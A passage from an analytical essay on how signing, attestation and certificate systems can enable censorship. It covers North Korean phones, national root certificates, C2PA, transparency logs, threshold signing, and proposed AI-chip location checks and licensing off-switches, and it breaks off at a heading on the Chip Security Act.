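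Walker thought this could happen without a conspiracy. Companies and politicians, most of them well-meaning, could promote each part on its own merits, as a solution to spam, viruses, piracy or the dangers children face online.

### How the predictions turned out

Walker expected the overwhelming majority of new computers to include trusted computing hardware by 2010. He was roughly right about the hardware but too early, since Windows did not officially require a TPM until Windows 11 in 2021. Phones now check the signatures of their operating systems and apps, and governments have had apps removed from app stores. Anderson's warning about bank accounts fits the experience of GrapheneOS users whose banking apps reject their phones. He also warned that courts could have electronic books "unpublished". In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles without a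 court order, because the seller had no right to sell them.

Walker's main prediction has not come true. He suggested that the new internet might replace the old one between 2008 and 2015, but web pages still don't need a registry's approval, and ordinary laptops still open unsigned documents. The signatures that spread across the web identify sites rather than their readers, and they made it harder for filters to block single pages.

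Walker himself saw a "huge, gaping, ugly hole" in the scheme. A registry cannot sign a page in advance if the server generates it for each visitor, as a search engine does. The problem has grown because social networks now generate a different page for every user.

### Signing everything

Almost all phone apps have signatures, and so do most websites, but most photographs and videos do not. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends concentrating on material whose authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information and evidence, and accepts that much of the internet will remain unauthenticated. If only that material is signed, a platform that refused unsigned pictures would lose most of its content.

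Governments and companies are pushing for wider use of signed media. In its guidance, the U.S. Department of Defense calls for "widespread adoption" of Content Credentials, the signed provenance information in the C2PA standard. Paquin expects that platforms may soon flag or favour media with a verified origin, much as trust on the web shifted to encrypted sites. As more media is signed, platforms lose less by refusing the rest. Refusing unsigned pictures would remove 95% of a platform's pictures if 5% were signed, but only 5% if 95% were signed.

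A state that controls people's devices can require signatures before signing is widespread. North Korea's first smartphones did not check signatures, according to Williams and Schiess. The state introduced the checks around 2012 and pushed owners to upgrade over the next two years. After that, unsigned files were useless on a phone. It is therefore mainly companies that need signing to be widespread before they refuse unsigned files, because they lose customers if they refuse too much.

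### Whether optional systems stay optional

C2PA (2024) responds to many of the harms in its own assessment by pointing out that its standard is "open, global and opt in". C2PA does not expect services with a broad user base, such as social media platforms, to require signed media, and so far the large platforms have not done so.

Public resistance may help keep it that way. Princeton CITP's *Techno-Lockdown Not Likely*, an early response to Walker, argued that a government that overused its internet controls would provoke a strong public backlash. Google's retreat from Web Environment Integrity in 2023 fits this prediction.

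But people resist only restrictions they notice. Walker's example was the home router, which by default blocks connections from outside and so keeps most people from running a website at home. Hardly anyone complained, because browsing and email still worked. Play Integrity similarly shuts out a small group with unusual phones, while most customers never learn that their bank checks their phone.

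A system can also be optional in name only. C2PA's assessment raises the possibility that creators will have to sign their work to rank well on social media, and that a government will require C2PA-based certification of AI models to ensure that "no anti-government outputs are possible." A platform or a parliament could override the coalition's opt-in rule, but it would have to decide to do so, and opponents could fight that decision when it came up. Walker's account makes the outcome look more inevitable than it has proved to be.

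### State control of keys and lists

Browser makers have refused to cooperate with a state before. Mozilla rejected Kazakhstan's root certificate, and four companies later blocked it even for people who had installed it. This is good evidence that a state cannot simply take over a trust list that a foreign company keeps.

However, Apple, one of those four companies, gave in when China and Russia wanted apps removed from its stores, probably because it had staff or sales at stake there. A list keeper is therefore less likely to refuse a government in a country where it has staff, factories or many customers. All four companies are American, so they would find it especially hard to resist an American court order.

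A state can also avoid foreign list keepers by controlling the software on its citizens' devices. 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea's Cellular Sector* (2026) counts at least 24 domestic phone brands, whose phones all appear to come from Chinese manufacturers. The brands install the operating system after the phones arrive, so the manufacturers don't control whose signatures the phones accept. Few other governments could do this without forcing people to give up their current phones.

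### Tracing signatures to people

Paquin's prototype shows that signatures do not have to identify anyone. With similar methods, a news agency could prove that one of its photographers took a picture without being able to find out which one, so nobody could force it to reveal the name.

A government that wants to identify people would not choose this technology. When a North Korean phone creates a file for its own use, the file's signature contains the phone's unique serial number. Williams and Schiess also examined official programs that add such signatures to other files so that a chosen phone can open them. To give a second phone access, the program adds that phone's number alongside the first, so a film that friends shared this way would contain a list of their phones' numbers. One escapee said he had to submit his name, address and occupation, with stamps from the police and the security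 agency, to get a phone. The authorities could probably trace many of these numbers to the phones' owners, although Williams and Schiess found no evidence that the authorities use such data for large-scale surveillance.

WITNESS criticised the first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content for not mentioning privacy, even though some of the marks the draft proposed could help to identify people.

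A device can block a file without knowing who made it, so traceable signatures matter mainly because they help states punish people for what they publish, and because fear of punishment keeps people from publishing at all.

### Ways around the checks

Some people get around even North Korea's system. Two escapees told Williams and Schiess that they had connected phones to a laptop and installed programs that gave them full control of the phones. One estimated that less than 10% of people might have tried this. The other thought about 30% of the university students he knew had done so. Some owners also found that the web browser opened files that other apps rejected.

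The state responded by moving the signature checks deeper into the operating system, and newer phones no longer allow file transfers by USB cable. A 2020 law punishes people who install "a phone manipulation program" with at least three months of labour. Later, according to North Korea Tech's *North Korea upgrades its Android security, says report*, owners had to install a new version of Android by the end of 2023 or lose their phones.

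Walker had predicted this kind of contest, in which clever users would keep finding holes and the authorities would keep closing them until too few people could get through to matter. A censor can tolerate a few students watching foreign films if most people are unable to watch them.

In most countries the alternatives are much better. Someone whose phone fails a bank's check can often use the bank's website or another bank. That person would have fewer alternatives if employers, payment services and government identity apps all adopted the same check.

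### What signatures add to ordinary censorship

States already censor effectively without signatures. Kazakhstan blocks news sites, and many governments arrest people for what they post. Fortune (2025) describes a North Korean phone that replaced popular South Korean words with approved terms and took a screenshot every five minutes for officials to inspect. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that signatures add little to these methods.

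North Korea's history is the best evidence against that view. Before the signature checks, the state already cut people off from the internet and punished them for having foreign media, yet they used their phones to share South Korean dramas, pop songs and novels. 38 North's *The Regime Strikes Back* (2017) reports that people who had used phones there confirmed that the update effectively ended this sharing. Their accounts don't measure how much sharing fell, and the 2020 law suggests that foreign media still circulated in other ways. But the signature checks apparently stopped people from sharing files on their phones, which filtering and arrests had failed to do.

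A censor would find it harder to block a film with a filter than with a signature requirement. Suppose the film circulates in a thousand versions, with different subtitles, cuts and compression. If the filter recognises only exact copies, the censor has to obtain every version and add an entry for each. A phone that requires a signature rejects all thousand unsigned versions, as well as any unsigned film made later.

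The government then has to approve files. North Korea can manage this because it approves relatively few, but no government could have officials inspect every photograph in a country where people post millions a day. It would have to use software to check them or give signing keys to people it trusted. Walker expected newspapers to sign their own pages and to lose that privilege if they abused it. A government that gave keys to registered journalists would have less control over each article, but the journalists would have a strong reason to censor themselves.

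Withdrawing a picture after publication would be harder, at least with C2PA. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that the standard makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, and that some checking tools accept certificates they should detect as compromised. This is bad for security, but it also means a government could not make a picture fail every check by having the photographer's certificate revoked.

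Signatures can protect dissidents too. A photographer who documents abuses can use a signature to answer a government that calls the pictures fake, and an opposition party that signs all its videos gives supporters a reason to doubt an unsigned one. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) warns that authoritarian governments could also use C2PA to make their propaganda more credible. The protection for dissidents comes from people being able to check signatures and doesn't require any device to block unsigned files, so it is a good argument for voluntary signing but not for default refusal.

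### The premises in five cases

| | Nearly universal signing | Default refusal | State control of keys or list | Signatures traceable to people | No practical alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan's root | Yes, for popular websites | Yes, for most intercepted sites | No; it had a root, but browser makers blocked it | No | No; VPNs and Tor |
| Russia's root | Yes, for popular websites | Partly; browsers warn or block | Partly; Yandex Browser and some apps accept the root | No; certificates name sites | Partly; some banks need the root |
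| North Korea's devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; a phone's own files contain its number | Yes, for most people |
| C2PA as deployed | No | No | No known case | Partly; naming is optional, but CAs may keep records | No |
| Phone attestation | Yes, on most modern phones | Partly; some banks and government apps | No known case | No; the report describes the device | Partly; other banks or a second phone |

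The argument depends most on default refusal and state control of the trust list, which are dangerous mainly when combined. In Kazakhstan, default refusal worked against the state because browsers rejected its false certificates. If the government had controlled the browsers' trust lists, the browsers would have accepted those certificates without a warning. Widespread signing and the lack of alternatives affect how many people a state can control, and traceable signatures make those people easier to punish.

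Only North Korea meets all or nearly all of the conditions, and its government imposed them deliberately on a population it already controlled. Its case shows how powerful signature checks can be under such a government, but it is not evidence for Walker's more worrying idea that a free country could drift into the same position through a series of well-meant improvements. None of the other four cases has reached that position.

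Phone attestation has come closest to becoming a censorship tool. Some services already refuse phones that fail it, and Google and Apple, which largely decide which phones pass, have given in to government demands over apps. But no government is known to have ordered either company to fail a phone because of the software its owner chose.

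## Technical and institutional limits on key holders

Nothing in the design of phone attestation would stop Google or Apple from obeying an order to make a particular kind of phone fail the check. Some other signing systems have safeguards that prevent a key holder from misusing a key alone, or at least expose the misuse afterwards.

### Transparency logs

The intruder at DigiNotar could use false certificates for weeks because nobody outside the company could see that they existed. In response, engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which aims to make every certificate public. *Certificate Transparency*, published by transparency.dev, describes how the process works.

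1. A site's owner asks a CA for a certificate, and the CA checks that the owner controls the domain.
2. The CA writes a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The final certificate has to include receipts from the logs, so the CA needs something to send them first.
3. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours.
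4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the owner. Chrome and Safari reject certificates with fewer than two timestamps. Firefox for desktop has required logging since version 135, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*.
5. The log hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The operator signs the last hash, which would change if anyone altered or removed an entry.
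6. Monitors, which anyone can run, download new entries and alert the owners of the names in them.

Checking a log takes little computation. Proving that a log of a million certificates contains a particular one takes only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

In September 2025 the logs exposed false certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued 12 of them without permission since February 2024. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys were destroyed, but it found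 no sign that anyone had used the certificates.

These certificates had been appearing in public logs for 18 months. Cloudflare runs a log and a monitoring service, but its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its staff also misjudged two private reports and began to investigate only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a Mozilla mailing list. Three of the certificates were still valid that day. Microsoft, whose trust list included Fina, blocked the certificates within 11 hours, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

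In 2023, the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service with servers in Germany, discovered that someone had been intercepting their users' traffic, possibly for six months. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* says that the investigators suspected a government order to the two hosting companies, but neither the companies nor the German government had confirmed one. The interceptor could redirect the servers' traffic, so it passed Let's Encrypt's automatic domain check and received genuine certificates. Let's Encrypt logs the certificates it issues, so anyone monitoring the logs could have spotted these at once, but the operators noticed the interception only when one of the certificates expired. Unredacted's *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) announced that another messaging service would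 start monitoring its own domains.

Logs therefore make it harder to use a false certificate secretly, but they do not prevent its use. A state could also keep the certificate out of public view. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that an attacker could do this by stealing the keys of one CA and two logs, or by compelling the key holders to sign. This is even easier with a national root that users install themselves, as in Kazakhstan. Firefox's rule covers only CAs in Mozilla's root program, so false certificates under such a root need not appear in any log.

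### Witness cosigning

Syta and colleagues proposed making secret signing harder by having independent witnesses see each statement before anyone's software accepts it. The signer publishes its public key together with those of its witnesses. Before issuing a certificate or a software update, the signer sends it to the witnesses, who check what they can and add their signatures. The user's software accepts the result only if enough witnesses have signed, for example half of them.

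The software can check these signatures without contacting anyone, so the check still works when a state controls the internet provider and blocks a user's access to honest logs. An interceptor would have to control the signer's key and many witnesses' keys, or else show the false statement to an honest witness, who could publish it.

Witnesses usually cannot tell whether a certificate is false, because only the CA knows who passed the domain check. They can make sure that a log never drops an entry and that the public can see conflicting certificates, so cosigning mainly deters attackers who need secrecy. Witnesses could also veto suspicious certificates, and Syta and colleagues suggest letting browser makers do so temporarily. But they acknowledge that a veto could block legitimate certificates too. A state that controlled enough witnesses could use the veto to shut out a site.

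The method is fast enough for large groups. In tests that simulated the witnesses and the delays between them on up to 32 computers, 8,192 witnesses produced a joint signature in slightly over two seconds. The signature was about 100 bytes.

Finding independent witnesses has been harder. Sigsum, a free logging system that some software projects use to sign their releases, included three witnesses in its first standard set of rules for production use. The three companies running them have the same parent company, as Rudberg (2026) concedes in *Named policies for Sigsum*, so an order to the parent might reach all three.

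Cosigning may soon reach ordinary websites. In the draft internet standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the CA first adds an entry to its own log, and cosigners then sign the state of the log. The certificate consists of the site's details, a proof that they are in the log, and these signatures. Google plans to bring in existing log operators in early 2027 and open a new trust list to more CAs later that year (*Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*, 2026).

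Google's claim that it will be "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree" is too strong. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a dishonest CA could log an entry and refuse to show its contents, unless browsers require some cosigners to keep full copies. If browsers accept any one of three cosigners, the CA could also show each a different log. Requiring two of the three would help, because any two pairs share at least one cosigner, who would notice the difference if honest. But a state could instead pressure the browser makers, who will choose the cosigners.

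### Threshold signing

In threshold signing, at least k of n key holders must cooperate to produce a signature. Suppose the private key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to sign. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and gives the holders the values of y = 7 + 4x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two points determine the line, and the key is its value at x = 0. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can have any value at x = 0. If three of five holders must cooperate, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real schemes use enormous numbers and calculate with remainders.

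*RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) describes FROST, a method in which the holders sign together without ever reassembling the key. Each holder computes part of a signature, and a coordinator combines the parts. The result passes the same check as a signature from a single key holder. A dealer who creates the key and distributes the shares could keep a copy and sign alone, so the holders can instead generate their shares jointly.

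Suppose three of five key holders must sign, and someone can corrupt each holder with an independent probability of 0.1. The probability that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, since there are ten ways to choose the three. Adding the cases of four (0.00045) and five (0.00001) gives a probability of about 0.0086 that enough holders are corrupt to sign, compared with 0.1 for a single holder.

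The price is that three refusals block a lawful signature. If each holder also refuses or is unreachable with an independent probability of 0.1, different rules give these results:

| Who must sign | Probability of misuse | Probability that lawful use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any one of five | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| Any three of five | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| All five | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

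This benefit disappears if one government can compel three of the five holders. If the chance that it orders them to sign is 0.1, the chance of misuse is at least 0.1, no better than with one holder. The government could also order all three to refuse, which would block every signature. If it can compel only two, it needs at least one of the other three to be corrupt, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The chance that it both orders a signature and gets one is then about 0.027. The number of holders therefore matters less than how many of them any one government can compel.

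The root of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, is a prominent example of shared control. The authenticity of the directory's signed answers ultimately depends on one key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate that key. A hardware module contains the whole key, and the officers' cards only unlock the module, so the threshold applies to access rather than to the signature itself. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, while the officers keep the keys to the boxes.

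In April 2020 the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. According to Domain Incite, those assigned to the California site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Four sent their box keys to IANA's staff, who stood in for them while they watched online. IANA had also raised the possibility of drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system.

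The officers had agreed to the arrangement, so it was not an abuse, but it showed that the staff could operate the key without any officer in the room. Damas's *The Best Laid Plans…* mentions that both sites are in the United States. American authorities could therefore in principle seize the equipment and drill the boxes, wherever the officers live. Drilling would achieve nothing if the officers used true threshold signing and kept their shares at home.

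A CA could also separate approving a certificate from signing it. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, by a former consultant to DigiNotar, proposes two programs in separate protected hardware. One would check the application, and the other would hold the key and sign only after verifying the first program's attestation and decision. An intruder like DigiNotar's could not get a certificate just by sending the signing module a request. A state could still compel the chip's manufacturer to vouch for altered software. A state that could redirect a site's traffic, as the interceptor did at jabber.ru, could also pass the domain check without corrupting anyone, and neither this design nor threshold signing would prevent that.

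### Limits on names and several independent roots

A name constraint is an entry in a CA's certificate that limits which names the CA may certify, for example to addresses ending in .in. Browsers that enforce the constraint reject the CA's certificates for any other name. If CNNIC had put one in the certificate it gave MCS, those browsers would have rejected the false Google certificates. Browser makers can also impose a limit, as Google did with India's root in 2014. It is hard to know whether that limit has stopped an attack, since an interceptor has little reason to try a certificate that Chrome will reject.

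Limiting a national root to domestic sites protects foreign sites but leaves domestic ones exposed, including those of the government's critics. Such a limit is also impractical for commercial CAs with customers all over the world. A state that cannot use its own root to issue a certificate for Gmail could compel one of these CAs to issue it instead.

Name constraints also do not help a site that cannot get a certificate. Having several independent roots lets a site refused by one CA go to another. The Russian banks that lost their GlobalSign certificates moved to HARICA and then TrustAsia. But the web accepts a signature from any one trusted CA, and the table shows how this rule increases the risk from corrupt CAs. If each of five CAs has a 0.1 probability of being corrupted, the chance that at least one is corrupted is 0.41.

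Syta and colleagues explain that Tor's software accepts a list of the network's relays only if a majority of nine directory servers have signed it. One corrupt server therefore cannot get a false list accepted, and the network can still operate if four servers are unavailable. Syta and colleagues doubt that nine servers are enough to protect against powerful states, which could target them all.

Independent trust lists can also limit the damage. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default, so its false certificates endangered mainly people whose software used Microsoft's list. A state can overcome this protection with one law that binds every root program, and all four major root programs are in the United States.

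### Proving membership without identity

A key holder that can recognise individuals can refuse or report them one by one. Anonymous attestation limits this power by letting a device prove that it is an approved model without revealing which device it is.

One method is a blind signature. Suppose a manufacturer has the small RSA key from the earlier example, with a public exponent of 3, a private exponent of 7 and a modulus of 33. A phone creates a token whose hash is 4, picks a random number, 2, and sends the manufacturer 4 × 2³ = 32. The manufacturer confirms that the phone is genuine and signs the 32 by calculating the remainder when 32⁷ is divided by 33, which is also 32. The phone divides this by its random number and gets 16, a valid signature on 4. When the phone later shows a website the token and the 16, even the manufacturer cannot match them to the 32 it signed.

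Apple's anonymous tokens for websites use blind signatures, so the method works at scale. Zero-knowledge proofs can similarly hide who signed a photograph, as in Paquin's prototype.

Anonymity does not help users when a service rejects their whole group. A bank that rejects GrapheneOS will still reject a phone that proves only that it is a GrapheneOS phone. Schoen's owner override would hide the operating system too. A state could also order the manufacturer to stop issuing tokens to a particular phone, identify the user by internet address or login, or ban anonymous tokens. It would have a reasonable argument for a ban, because anonymity makes it harder to block a criminal who extracts one phone's key and shares it.

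### Keys and mandates that expire

An expiry date limits how long a stolen key or a false certificate remains useful, even if nobody notices the misuse. The interception at jabber.ru came to light because a false certificate expired. Leaving a key in service for years is dangerous, as Microsoft found in 2023 when Storm-0558 used a key that dated from 2016.

The operators of the Domain Name System's root limit each signature from its main key to 21 days. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that each ceremony produces three months of signatures in advance, so someone who stole only the signatures could not use them for long. Replacing the key itself has been harder. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* says the original plan was to replace it every three years, but after the 2018 replacement the next one slipped to 2026.

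Exemptions can also weaken expiry. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward Together* says that new rules often exempt existing CAs, which leaves outdated practices in use "effectively indefinitely."

A government that can compel one signature can usually compel its replacement, and short lifetimes also give key holders more chances to refuse.

A legal mandate can also expire, which forces the government to justify it again. This allows debate but doesn't guarantee change. In 2008, the US Congress passed Section 702, a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

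### Who is free to act

Threshold signing and name constraints can stop misuse even if nobody notices it, while logs and witnesses only produce evidence that someone must act on. In the Fina case, Zhang could publish the evidence, Cloudflare could complain, and Microsoft could block the certificates without Croatia's permission.

Any of these freedoms may be missing when a state is behind the misuse. A local researcher may fear arrest, and a bank may not want to accuse its own government. The British government opposed even official confirmation that it had given Apple a notice. Under Article 45a of the EU's eIDAS regulation, a national supervisor can ask a browser maker to end its measures against a certificate. Logs are therefore most useful when someone beyond the state's reach monitors them and a list keeper can remove a root without the state's consent.

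Exposure does not deter some governments. Kazakhstan openly told its citizens to install its certificate, so a log entry would have revealed little that they did not know. Browser makers made the certificate useless by blocking it.

Certificate logs also record only what CAs have signed. If a CA turns a customer away, or Google fails a phone at a government's request, the logs have no entry for it. The public may learn of it only if the person affected complains, as Ivan did about Certum.

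## AI chips that report on, limit or permit their own use

A phone that fails Google's attestation check still works, although a banking app may refuse to open on it. Some proposals for governing AI would go further and make a chip stop computing unless it has a current signed permit. Others would only have the chip report its location or how much it has computed. Researchers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms.

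### Why AI governance turns to chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to ship. A few companies also dominate the supply, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC needs. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a rule about them would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

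Governments also use the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of what a model can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But developers report these totals themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

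Export controls are similarly hard to enforce. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but an official who approves a sale to Malaysia cannot easily tell whether the chip stays there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, has so few resources that stopping smugglers has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

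### Reports on a chip's identity and workload

An AI chip can attest much as a laptop does, by signing an auditor's challenge together with a description of its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The auditor then knows that the answer came from a genuine chip of a certain model.

Proving what the chip has been doing is harder. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, already counts its operations, data traffic and power use, and a chip could in principle sign such totals. But an auditor can learn little about a training run from one chip's total. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach the EU's threshold, while 10,000 of them would reach it in about 12 days. The auditor therefore has to add up the totals from thousands of chips and find out which of them worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between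 chips, which could help the auditor verify which chips were connected. The same feature could limit how many chips an owner may connect.

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter on the chip. The cheapest is to adapt the existing counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify the count. The second adds a separate processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole system depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The third spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, so an attacker has to defeat many of them, but no enclosure protects them all. Ansari would use the existing counters for companies that cooperate with a domestic regulator and the enclosed processor where more is at stake.

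A chip signs its reports with a private key, and auditors trust them because the manufacturer has certified that key with its own. Someone who misused the manufacturer's certifying key could vouch for chips that do not exist, or for an ordinary computer that imitates one. Whoever collects the reports can learn how much computing a company does and when, which would interest its competitors. The reports cannot stop a chip from running, although a regulator could punish its owner for what they contain.

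### Location checks by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left, the signals have covered at most 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server.

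A server at a known location can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its signed reply. Signals travel through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. A cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer a server in Singapore over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds, whatever software its owner installs. A cheating owner can add more delay, but this only makes the chip look further away. The check depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip, since anyone with a copy could answer from somewhere else.

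Several servers in different places can narrow the location down, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. The location also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet and the chip would still pass the check.

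Smugglers can more simply keep the chip off the internet or never run the checking software. The regulator then knows that the chip is missing, but not where it is. An inspector can still ask the original buyer what happened to it.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips, and the tool uses server data and communication delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News adds that the tool's signed reports work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Researchers have separately demonstrated delay checks on the older H100, Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

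The chip signs its answers with its own key, so the manufacturer again decides which chips count as genuine. But whoever runs the servers, probably the manufacturer or a government contractor, measures the delay, and a dishonest operator could exaggerate it to make an honest owner's chip seem out of place. An operator or an intruder could also learn where every reporting chip is and so map a country's AI data centres. The location check cannot switch a chip off unless it is combined with another mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues mention one possibility, geolocking, which stops a chip from working in a prohibited place.

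### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a fresh signed permit to keep working. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the procedure.

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with its private key. The result is the licence.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and confirms that the licence matches its current random number.
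4. The chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new 128-bit number matching an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The licensing is "offline" because the chip doesn't need a live connection to the authoriser. The owner could bring in the licence on a storage device.

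The important secret in this system is the authoriser's private key. It never enters the chip, so an owner who takes the chip apart can find only the public key. Petrie does not settle who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement.

The authoriser could stop a company from using chips it has already paid for by not answering its requests. A website owner refused by one CA can apply to another, as the sanctioned Russian banks did, but the owner of a licensed chip needs a licence signed with a key the chip accepts. The requests would also show the authoriser which chips are in use and roughly how much they compute. A thief with a copy of the key could issue unlimited licences to smuggled chips.

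### Built-in off-switches

By "kill switch", most people mean an off-switch that shuts a chip down when it receives a signed order. Petrie rejects this approach because the order cannot reliably reach a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. In his design, the chip shuts down unless it keeps receiving licences, so keeping it offline does not help a thief.

In earlier work, Petrie and colleagues proposed putting the licence check in the chip's firmware, which would be the fastest version to introduce. But a sophisticated attacker might have to defeat only one component. The newer design repeats the check in thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block also does some of the chip's essential work, such as routing data, but only while the chip has a licence. An attacker would have to disable the checks in most of the blocks without disrupting that work.

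The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it with their own, or replace it after the matching private key is stolen. Microsoft and Mozilla sent out new software when they stopped trusting DigiNotar, but no update can change a key in the silicon. Whoever stole the private key could license the affected chips for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and having several parties cooperate to sign.

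Losing the key would be worse for the chips' owners. If an attacker destroyed every copy, each chip would use up its allowance and stop for good. A data centre worth billions of dollars would be useless, even though its hardware was undamaged. Backups in several places make this less likely, but each is another copy that someone could steal.

Even an honest authoriser could leave chips unusable if it became unreachable. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. However, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data centre that lost both its power and its connection in a storm could not restart its chips until someone delivered new licences by satellite or by hand.

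Chip makers may already have a weaker power of this kind. Modern AI chips generally run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and a manufacturer could sign an update that slows or disables the chip. An owner who distrusted the update could refuse it, unlike a built-in licence check, but would miss security fixes.

### How close these mechanisms are

| Mechanism | Key and likely holder | What a misuser could do | State in late 2026 |
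|---|---|---|---|
| Identity report | The chip's key, which the manufacturer certifies | Learn which chips an owner has; vouch for fake ones | On sale |
| Workload report | The same | Learn how much an owner computes; falsify the total | Counters exist, but a secure meter needs research |
| Location check | The same, plus servers run by a company or government | Learn where chips are; make an honest owner look like a smuggler | Software in use; precision limited |
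| Offline licensing | The authoriser's private key, perhaps with a regulator or several states | Deny use; license smuggled chips | Proposed designs |
| Built-in off-switch | The same, with the public key fixed in the chip | Deny use; disable chips for good by destroying the key | Proposed designs |

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, some of which need no change to the chip. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

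Secure metering on the chip is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, other countries may make more of their own advanced chips, which would leave the few companies that now dominate the supply with less power to impose a common design.

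Physical security is a problem for all of these mechanisms, because the chip spends years in the hands of the owner it is supposed to check. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken the protections of attestation hardware now on sale. Someone who gets a chip's key this way can sign false reports that a remote auditor will accept. Petrie's design keeps the licensing secret out of the owner's reach, but it has not been built, so no one has been able to test it against a real attack.

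Ansari argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof chips. Nuclear inspectors put seals on equipment so that they can see whether someone has opened it, and AI chips could similarly show signs of tampering. This is a sensible standard for a treaty that allows inspectors into data centres. It would do little against smuggling, because inspectors would not have access to the smuggled chips.

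### The Chip Security Act

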